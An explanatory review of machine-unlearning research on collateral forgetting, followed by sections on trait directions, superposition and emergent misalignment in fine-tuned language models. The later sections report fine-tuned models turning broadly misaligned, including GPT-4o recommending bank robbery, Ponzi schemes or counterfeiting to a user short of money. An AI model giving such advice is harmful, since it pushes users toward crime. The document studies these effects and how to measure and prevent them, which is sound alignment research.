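The ideal result of unlearning is the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning methods try to approximate this model with much less compute.

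The retrained model also shows which side effects are legitimate. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted half the photos of couches from a training set and retrained an image classifier on the rest. The new classifier still recognized 47% of the deleted couches, because it had learned from the remaining ones what couches look like. An unlearning method that reduced this figure to zero would have removed too much. Dolgova and Stich use "collateral forgetting" to mean damage to examples that retraining would have preserved.

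Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so most studies of these models compare the unlearned model with the original. That comparison can't separate collateral forgetting from changes that the deletion would have caused anyway.

Three common methods work as follows:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set, moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats.
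- Random labeling replaces the correct answers in the forget set with random ones and then trains on them in the ordinary way. Over many steps, this pulls the model toward giving every possible answer the same probability.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) changes hidden states. It pushes the hidden states of forget examples at one layer toward random directions and holds those of retain examples at their original values. Only the feed-forward weights in that layer and the two before it change.

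Developers often combine gradient ascent or random labeling with ordinary training on the retain set.

### Why the damage is greatest nearby

Dolgova and Stich calculated the damage from gradient ascent exactly for linear regression, where the prediction for an input *x* is *x* · θ. Let *e*_f be the model's error on the deleted example *x*_f, meaning its prediction minus the target, and let *e*_q be its error on a kept example *x*_q. The squared error on the deleted example has the gradient 2*e*_f *x*_f, so one step of gradient ascent moves the parameters by 2η*e*_f *x*_f. The two errors then become

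new *e*_f = (1 + 2η‖*x*_f‖²) *e*_f

new *e*_q = *e*_q + 2η⟨*x*_q, *x*_f⟩ *e*_f

Here ⟨*x*_q, *x*_f⟩ is the dot product of the two inputs, which is also the tangent kernel of a linear model. The error on the deleted example grows by the same factor at every step. Adding up *T* steps, the error on the kept example becomes *e*_q + α*e*_f, with both errors measured before unlearning and

α = ⟨*x*_q, *x*_f⟩ × [(1 + 2η‖*x*_f‖²)^*T* − 1] / ‖*x*_f‖²

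The squared error is then *e*_q² + 2α*e*_q*e*_f + α²*e*_f². Suppose the targets contain random noise with variance σ². In a large training set, the two original errors are almost uncorrelated, so the middle term averages close to zero, and *e*_f² averages close to σ². Retraining without one example barely changes the error on the others. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent therefore adds about

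⟨*x*_q, *x*_f⟩² × *c*σ²

to the squared error on the kept example. The factor *c* depends on the step size, the number of steps and the length of *x*_f, but not on the kept example.

For example, inputs of length 1, η = 0.05 and ten steps give a *c* of about 2.5. A kept example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one then gains 2.1σ² of squared error. At a cosine similarity of 0.3 it gains 0.23σ², and a perpendicular example gains none. Because the dot product is squared, an example at −0.9 gains as much error as one at 0.9. Running twenty steps raises *c* to about 33, so stopping too late does far more damage.

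The effect of random labeling spreads in a similar way. In a model with two classes, random labeling pulls the logits of the forget examples toward zero. A kept example's logit moves with them to the extent that its vector lies in the space spanned by the forget examples' vectors.

### Digits and couches

Dolgova and Stich first tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by making a network forget every 9. With both gradient ascent and random labeling, the digits whose internal vectors were closer to those of the 9s lost more accuracy relative to a network retrained without the 9s.

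The couch experiment used a standard image network and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last row shows the paper's own method, which uses a local teacher.

| | All kept photos | Kept couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
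| Random labeling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the kept couches by 33 points, although the first column shows almost no damage. Couches make up only about 0.5% of the kept photos, so this loss lowers the overall average by less than 0.2 points. The method left accuracy at about 67% on both the couches it was supposed to forget and those it was supposed to keep, so it failed to distinguish between them.

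Across all the classes, the unlearned model differed more from the retrained model on photos that were more similar to the forget set, both in accuracy and in the probability assigned to the correct class. Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern when they deleted half of each of five other classes, such as sharks and oak trees.

### Why training on kept examples does not protect new ones

Dolgova and Stich prove that, in the linear case, training on the retain set repairs the damage to the kept examples but not to new examples near the deleted ones.

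Suppose a two-class model has one kept example, (1, 0), with a logit of 2, and one deleted example, (0.8, 0.6). The retrained model has the shortest parameter vector that fits the kept example, which is (2, 0). An unlearned model must also fit the kept example, but random labels force its logit for the deleted example to zero, so its parameters are (2, −2.67). A new example halfway between the two is (0.9, 0.3).

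| | Logit after retraining | Logit after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept example | 2 | 2 |
| Deleted example | 1.6 | 0 |
| New example, halfway between | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The model fits the kept example perfectly, so the problem doesn't show up there. The new example is an equal mix of the kept and deleted examples, so it gets half the deleted example's error, 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. More training on the kept example cannot fix this, because it has no error left to correct. The error arises because the deleted example's target was set to zero, while the retrained model would have given it a logit of 1.6 because it resembles the kept example.

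Local teacher distillation replaces the random labels with better targets:

1. Find the kept examples whose internal vectors are most similar to the average of the forget set. The couch experiment used 1,000.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those examples only.
3. Record the probabilities that the teacher gives to each class for every forget example.
4. Train the original model on the retain set with its true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

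The teacher has never seen the deleted couches, so its guesses about them should resemble those of a retrained model. It recognized 47.9% of them, and the retrained model recognized 47.4%. The whole procedure took about 4 minutes, compared with 26 for retraining.

The neighbors matter mainly where the theory predicts. When Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on random kept photos instead of neighbors, the final model was equally accurate on the kept couches (97.6%), but less accurate on the deleted couches (20.0%) and new ones (37.6%). The difference on new couches is uncertain because those figures varied by several points between runs.

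On new couches, the method matched the retrained model less closely than random labeling did. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, accuracy on the rest was 75.6%, compared with 98.8% after retraining. Averaging the forget set makes sense only when its members resemble each other, as couches do. A more varied forget set might need several teachers.

### Neighboring facts in language models

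*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduces a benchmark for unlearning facts taken from two public knowledge graphs. If a model has to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, the benchmark also tests rewordings, the same fact asked in reverse, and questions that reach the fact through two or three links. The facts the model should keep, such as Einstein's place of birth, concern the same subject, but their answers are more than three links from the removed answer in the graph, so the benchmark leaves out some of the closest neighbors.

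Dahal and colleagues also propose a method called NEDS. It lowers the probability of the removed answer with negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO that uses only a rejected answer, while training the model on the ten most similar facts in the surrounding graph. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The forgetting score is 1 when the model's answers share no words with the correct ones, and the score for kept facts is 1 when the answers contain all the correct words.

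| | Forgetting, direct question | Forgetting, reverse question | Kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Instruction in the prompt to refuse | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

NPO often left the reverse question unaffected, so it spread too little, while AlphaEdit damaged facts that should have been kept and did not reliably remove the target. The last column measures more than damage. NPO raised it from 0.73 to 0.94, and unlearning one fact is very unlikely to teach a model others, so some of the change presumably reflects how the model words its answers.

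NEDS seemed to do more damage to kept facts whose hidden representations were more similar to those of the removed facts. After unlearning, the most similar quarter of kept facts had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter. Dahal and colleagues do not give the two groups' probabilities before unlearning, so part of this gap may have existed already.

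NEDS did much worse on RWKU, an older benchmark in which models have to forget what they know about real-world entities. The score for neighboring facts fell from 90.7 to 57.7, compared with 85.3 after gradient ascent and 86.7 after NPO, although NEDS also removed more of the target. Dahal and colleagues attribute the drop to the close ties between targets and neighbors in RWKU. Their training data may also explain it, because for this test they drew the examples of what the model should retain from general tests of reasoning, truthfulness and fluency, which did nothing specific to protect the neighbors.

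Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, tested that kind of protection more directly. Their method uses reinforcement learning to penalize the tokens that carry a fact, such as the title of a novel, and to reward refusals. They found that kept examples closer to the forget set in representation space changed more after unlearning. They therefore changed how often each kept example appears in training:

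weight = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / (α*N*))

*N* is the number of kept examples, and rank 1 is the closest to the forget set. α is the fraction of kept examples that get extra weight, and β sets how much they get. With 1,000 kept examples, α = 0.2 and β = 2, the closest example appears about three times as often as a distant one, the hundredth appears twice as often, and those beyond the two-hundredth get no extra weight.

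On RWKU with Llama 3, this raised the score for neighboring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed. The comparison changed only how often the model trained on each kept example, so it is good causal evidence that training on neighboring facts protects them. However, the original model scored 87.6, so the extra weight recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

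### When connected facts are forgotten first

Facts within the forget set also affect each other. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) made four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters forget either the Harry Potter books or US senators from 2000 to 2010. They measured connectedness with a graph that links names appearing together in the source text. A question scores higher when it names more people or things close to the graph's central figures. This kind of nearness differs from distance between vectors.

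Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to continue prompts about the topic with generic text, lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other text, made the correlations negative in all eight combinations of model and topic, between −0.14 and −0.25.

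Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those others damages it again. The first-order rule makes this plausible, but a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected entities, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the bill's name. After generic-text training, naming more entities raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69%, and naming fewer lowered it from 74% to 12%. After gradient ascent, naming more lowered the share from 13% to 4%, and naming fewer raised it from 37% to 62%.

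This shows that the wording of a question has a large effect, but not necessarily that the structure of the stored knowledge does. A bill's name gives the model an extra clue, but after gradient ascent the name may instead trigger the suppression that training attached to it. The starting figures after gradient ascent are also puzzling, because the model answered 37% of the well-connected questions in this test correctly and only 13% of the poorly connected ones, which is the opposite of the negative correlation.

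### A controlled test of entanglement

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different facts within one model, which differ in many ways besides their vectors. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods fixed.

They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent group, and all other articles were the retain set. To separate biology from the rest, the researchers used selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every block for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. It treats training examples in three ways:

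- On biology articles, only the reserved parameters change.
- On a random 10% of the other articles, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
- On the remaining 90%, all parameters train as usual.

The six models used this masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. Wybitul and colleagues then measured the distance between groups of final hidden states in three ways. By all three measures, biology moved farther from the retain set as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. The distance between the retain set and the adjacent group also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

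Next, they applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the reserved parameters. The first was a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The third was RMU. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which cuts the probability of a typical biology token by about a third. The table shows how much more the loss on kept text rose in the model without masking than in the most separated models.

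| Method | Ratio of damage to kept text |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 |
| RMU | about 4 |

The result is clearest for gradient ascent, where the models trained with at least 60% masking formed one group and the rest formed another, matching the jump in the hidden states. For weight divergence, the error ranges overlap. RMU did so little damage to kept text that the ratio of 4 is between very small amounts, and the model with 20% masking did as well as the most separated models.

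The adjacent articles were a harder test because none of the methods trained on them. With gradient ascent, damage to these articles was again about four times as large in the model without masking. With weight divergence, the models ranked in the same order by damage, but their error ranges overlapped, and with RMU there was no clear order.

This is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement contributes to collateral forgetting, but Wybitul and colleagues could not change entanglement alone. Masking changes the whole course of training and may alter other properties of the model. In particular, it concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters by design, and knowledge stored in one place might be easier to remove even if its hidden states still overlapped with those of other knowledge. An experiment that varied location and overlap separately could settle this.

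### Forgetting that skips the neighbors

In an earlier study, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) found a pattern that proximity alone does not explain. They tried to remove whole skills from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 21 tasks that included science questions, physical common sense and entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, then trained it on random ones, and tested it on new questions from the same task. Because each question had two possible answers, complete forgetting would bring accuracy down to 50%.

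The model learned to give near-random answers to the training questions in every task, but the effect on new questions varied widely. Accuracy on new questions often fell close to chance in entailment tasks, while in science and common sense tasks the model kept answering new questions correctly, even ones very similar to those in training. Training on 100 examples instead of 1,000, or on wrong answers instead of random ones, made little difference. GPT-J and GPT-2 showed broadly the same pattern.

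After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well but began to answer entailment questions at random. How much the model forgot depended mostly on the test task, not the training task. On many tasks, performance fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task.

Two measurements partly predicted which skills the model would lose. Forgetting generalized better in tasks whose questions had similar hidden states, which fits the geometric account because a change to one question should then affect the others. Forgetting also generalized better where the model had been less confident in its answers. A small change can reverse a close decision but not a confident one, so a distant task with many close decisions could lose more accuracy than a nearby task with few. Both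 relationships were weak, though, and neither measurement predicted which individual questions the model would forget.

Geometry therefore predicts how far an output moves better than it predicts whether the answer changes. It also doesn't explain why the model could still answer very similar science questions. One possible reason is that a large model simply memorizes a random answer for each training question. Zhang and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could still read the correct answers from the hidden states after successful forgetting, so the training had mainly changed how the model used the information.

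### When some damage is unavoidable

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when a small unlearning step must harm kept data. Let *g*_f and *g*_r be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set. A step Δθ of length at most *R* should satisfy two conditions:

*g*_f · Δθ ≥ *Q*

*g*_r · Δθ ≤ 0

The first raises the forget loss by at least *Q*, and the second prevents the retain loss from rising. If the angle φ between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the best permitted direction is the part of *g*_f perpendicular to *g*_r. That part has length ‖*g*_f‖ sin φ, so the forget loss can rise by at most *R*‖*g*_f‖ sin φ. Collateral forgetting is unavoidable when *Q* is larger than this, or equivalently when

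cos φ > √(1 − *Q*² / (*R*²‖*g*_f‖²))

A step that achieves half the largest rise in forget loss possible for its length will also raise the average retain loss if the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients exceeds 0.87. If a tenth of the largest rise is enough, the threshold is 0.995. Small steps can therefore avoid this damage unless the two gradients point in almost the same direction.

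Chen and colleagues tested the idea by mixing increasing numbers of ordinary photos into a forget set, which made it more like the retain set. The dot product of the two sets' gradients rose almost in step with the share of ordinary photos, and every unlearning method they tried worked less well. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set raised the dot product by about half. Their own method, which meets the two conditions when it can, still raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss.

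The condition applies to one small step, and the dot product tended to grow as unlearning continued, so unlearning that starts safely may not stay safe. The condition also covers only the average loss on the retain set, and gradient ascent on the couches shows that an average can be a poor guide to the nearest examples. Protecting every kept example separately is harder. If the forget gradient is a sum of kept examples' gradients with positive weights, any small step that raises the forget loss must also raise the loss on at least one of those examples.

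## Overlapping directions for traits, and emergent misalignment

Traits such as kindness, sarcasm and malice also correspond to vectors inside a language model, and these vectors overlap, just as those for words and facts do. A developer who strengthens one trait may therefore strengthen others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment.

### Traits as directions

A trait direction is a vector *d* along which a model's hidden states lie farther when the text shows more of the trait. Researchers often find one by averaging the hidden states for texts with the trait and subtracting the average for texts without it. If *d* has length 1, the dot product *d* · *h* measures how strongly the trait is present in the hidden state *h*. Steering adds *c* times *d* to the hidden state. This changes the measurement for a second trait, with direction *d′*, by

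*c*(*d′* · *d*)

This is the logit-change rule with trait directions in place of unembedding vectors. It holds exactly only at the steered layer, because later layers can transform the change. Some concepts also don't fit on a line, such as the months of the year, which Llama 3 represents as a ring.

A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional hidden state has to represent sarcasm as (1, 0), cooking as (−0.5, 0.87) and law as (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5. A sarcastic text about neither topic has the hidden state (1, 0), which measures 1 for sarcasm and −0.5 for each topic. If the model treats negative measurements as zero, only sarcasm remains, which is correct. A sarcastic text about cooking has the hidden state (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two directions,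 and both features now measure only 0.5. This interference adds little error overall as long as sarcasm and cooking rarely occur together.

Features that often occur together interfere less when their directions are close. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny network that stores six features in two dimensions and places those that occur together side by side. But closeness also makes two features hard to change separately. If sarcasm and cruelty had a cosine similarity of 0.8, steering that raised sarcasm by 1 would raise cruelty by 0.8.

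### Scales of meaning that move together

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. The ratings mostly follow three dimensions, which run from bad to good, weak to strong and passive to active. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looked for a similar structure in the token embeddings of three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

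For each of 28 scales, they took ten pairs of antonyms with embeddings *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results:

*d* = (1/10) Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) / ‖*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ‖

A word's cosine similarity to one of these directions correlated with people's ratings of the word, with coefficients of 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale.

Kozlowski and colleagues then measured 301 words on all 28 directions and found the combinations of scales that best captured how the words differed. Three combinations captured 40% to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The main one again ran from bad to good. These three are only a rough summary, since they miss about half of the variation. Many pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but a large share had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3.

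To test whether the overlap matters, the researchers moved a word's embedding along one direction by 35% of its length and asked the model about a different scale. For example, when they moved "winter" toward "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel", its answer shifted toward "kind". Across pairs of scales, the size of the unintended shift rose roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but still clear.

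Because the researchers moved the words themselves, the experiment shows that a word's position affects the model's answers. They did not change the angle between two scales, so the experiment doesn't prove that the angle sets the size of the shift. A model might also judge a more beautiful winter to be kinder because people tend to associate beauty with kindness in their writing.

When Kozlowski and colleagues separated the directions by whitening, a transformation that removes correlations among the embedding dimensions, agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the overlap evidently carries meaning. An editor who makes a story character kinder may well want the character to become gentler too, and that spread would count as propagation.

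### A request for wit that makes text more harassing

People also adjust traits by asking for them in a prompt. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) had Mistral 7B answer 100 ethical questions and then edit its answers to be "witty". A GPT-4 judge rated the witty versions more "harassing" than edits made without that instruction 78% of the time, and more "incendiary" 97% of the time.

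Their method predicts such pairs from gradients:

1. Give the model a prompt that includes a phrase such as "witty", and record the output.
2. Remove the phrase from the prompt. Compute the gradient of the recorded output's log probability with respect to the embedding of the first token the user typed. The gradient shows how that embedding would have to change to make the witty output more likely without the word "witty".
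3. Average the gradients over 100 prompts to get one vector for the phrase.
4. Look for pairs of phrases whose vectors have a very high cosine similarity, at least 0.93 for Mistral and 0.98 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.
5. Keep the pairs that people would not expect to go together, as judged unanimously by three annotators.

Jones and colleagues tested up to 30 of the resulting pairs in each setting. The table gives the average percentage of prompts on which asking for one phrase strengthened the other. The baseline pairs also surprised people, but the researchers chose them without using the vectors.

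| | Predicted pairs | Baseline pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, editing answers | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3, editing answers | 85.6 | 43.2 |
| Mistral, writing articles and letters | 66.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3, writing articles and letters | 79.7 | 48.1 |

The vectors clearly help, but the baseline is high, so the judge often finds side effects even in pairs picked without the vectors. The judge also only compares two texts, and does not decide whether either is harassing on its own. In one example where Llama 3 became more "unpleasant" when asked to be playful, it joked that wild animals don't need a photographer's "paparazzi vibes". Other cases are more serious. When asked for an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, Llama 3 wrote that the telescope had found water vapor on Mars, which the researchers count as dishonest.

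The comparison changes only the instruction, so the instruction causes the side effect. Cosine similarity only predicts the side effect, and it cannot capture effects that run in one direction, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in either order. For example, Jones and colleagues note that asking for "intelligent" text may always make it "engaging", even though asking for "engaging" text does not always make it "intelligent".

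### Emergent misalignment and weird generalization

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from narrow fine-tuning to unrelated subjects. It links behaviors that have less in common than wit and harassment, which are both matters of tone. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a user who needed money quickly by recommending robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting cash. Training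 on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about equally affected, so the effect does not depend on breaking that training.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received a score for each answer instead of text to imitate. Another model, prompted to be wrong, had written the fine-tuning examples, so they might have carried traces of a general intent to mislead. A score carries far less information, which suggests that the model already had some general representation of bad behavior that training strengthened.

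Even a narrow, harmless habit can change a model's behavior in general, an effect called weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer with archaic bird names, and it took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B. *Homeopathic Learning* includes a control in which the model learns the modern names of the same birds, to separate the effect of the names' age from the effect of birds as a subject.

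### The superposition account

Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by the closeness of features. They write a hidden state as a sum of feature directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by the strength *f*ᵢ of that feature:

*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Fine-tuning on insecure code should push the hidden state along the direction for insecure code, so Δ*h* ≈ α*d*_insecure. The strength of any other feature *j* then changes by

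Δ*f*ⱼ ≈ α(*d*ⱼ · *d*_insecure)

Fine-tuning that strengthens an insecure-code feature also strengthens a toxic feature if the two lie close together. The derivation of this effect assumes that fine-tuning pushes only along the intended feature and that the feature directions stay fixed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the two features lie close because careless code often appears online next to angry or abusive language, but they did not check this in training data.

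They found the features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They selected the 100 features that best distinguished insecure from secure code and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They then averaged the cosine similarities between the insecure-code features and their closest toxic features, and did the same for secure code. The table compares these averages with the number of misaligned answers to eight test questions, which was zero for every model before fine-tuning.

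| Model | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
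| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were. In the smallest Gemma model, features for incorrect health, career and legal advice had similarities of 0.25 to 0.28 with toxic features, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice.

The similarities predict the amount of misalignment less well. They match the order of the three Gemma models, but Llama has the highest similarity and the second-fewest misaligned answers. Over all five models, the rank correlation is only 0.3. Secure code also caused 56 misaligned answers in the smallest model, more than half as many as insecure code, although its features were far from the toxic ones. Since each list holds 100 features, a general feature for bad content could also appear on both lists and raise the average similarity even if different features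 don't overlap.

Minegishi and colleagues then tested whether they could use the geometry to choose training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to toxic features, and fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.70 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.77 |
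| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.82 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.76 |

Filtering by closeness cut the count by 34.5%, while random removal had almost no effect. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal. Filtering by closeness beat the language-model judge by only two answers, too few to show that it works better.

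The filter might work simply by separating insecure from secure code. The model gave 57 misaligned answers after training on the filtered data, close to the 56 it gave after training on secure code alone. But filtering raised perplexity on insecure code no more than random removal did, which suggests that plenty of insecure code remained in the training set. Either way, the filter changed the data without changing the angles between features, so Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

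### Persona features

Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, which reduces the loss when the model is fine-tuned on such examples. The character's other habits then appear in answers on unrelated topics.

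They looked for these characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, activates most on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

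Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the behavior. Minegishi and colleagues' measurements do not provide such evidence for their toxic features. The interventions do not show why fine-tuning strengthened the direction. It might help the model predict bad advice, or it might lie close to another direction that does.

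The feature can also serve as an early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad data, it became clearly stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point and began to rise only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

Emergent misalignment is more complicated than a model adopting a single evil character, however. Different training sets produced different kinds of misconduct. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and had a stronger feature for sarcasm in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four other models and found that most of the features with the largest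 changes had no obvious connection with alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or prompt. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant were among those that weakened, so losing good habits may matter as much as gaining bad ones.

Training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an equally quick recovery in its own experiments largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths were equalized, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has switched off a character.

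### Evidence against one shared direction

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts whose hidden states were closer to those of the training prompts. Its experiments covered 12 combinations of model and training set, with 822 user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the distance between each prompt's hidden state and the average hidden state of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. If fine-tuning had given the models a general evil character, one would expect bad behavior wherever a question allowed it, instead of mainly on prompts close to the training data.

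The pattern disappeared when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and instead told the models to be evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers. The models still gave harmful answers, but distance from the training data had no consistent relation to how harmful the answers were. Fine-tuning evidently does something different from a general instruction to be evil. It could still strengthen a character that appears mainly in contexts like those in training.

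These correlations overstate how well distance predicts the answer to an individual prompt, because they come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual prompts, and could account for 22% to 52% of the variation in their tests.

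The format of the training data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. The distance account predicts a drop for advice turned into code, because the test questions look more like requests for advice. A drop is harder to explain for code turned into advice.

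They also compared the misalignment directions that different training sets produce. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Some training sets therefore produce similar directions, but a developer cannot assume that removing a direction found in one misaligned model will repair another.

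### Why the broad solution is easier, and how to train a narrow one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same, but that ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce general misalignment instead. The general solution reaches a lower loss, holds up better when the model is perturbed and has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text. In the researchers' preregistered survey, experts had failed to predict that misalignment would spread so broadly.

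Zhang and colleagues report a compatible result. They varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

To get the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With new probabilities *p*ᵢ and original probabilities *q*ᵢ, one common form is

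KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model gives the harmful one a probability of 1%. The divergence is about 0.004 if fine-tuning raises that probability to 2%, and about 1.2 if fine-tuning raises it to 40%. If the loss includes this divergence on questions outside the narrow subject, it heavily penalizes a broad change, even one that would fit the training data slightly better. Kaplan and colleagues used the same kind of output penalty to stop a model from forgetting real cities.

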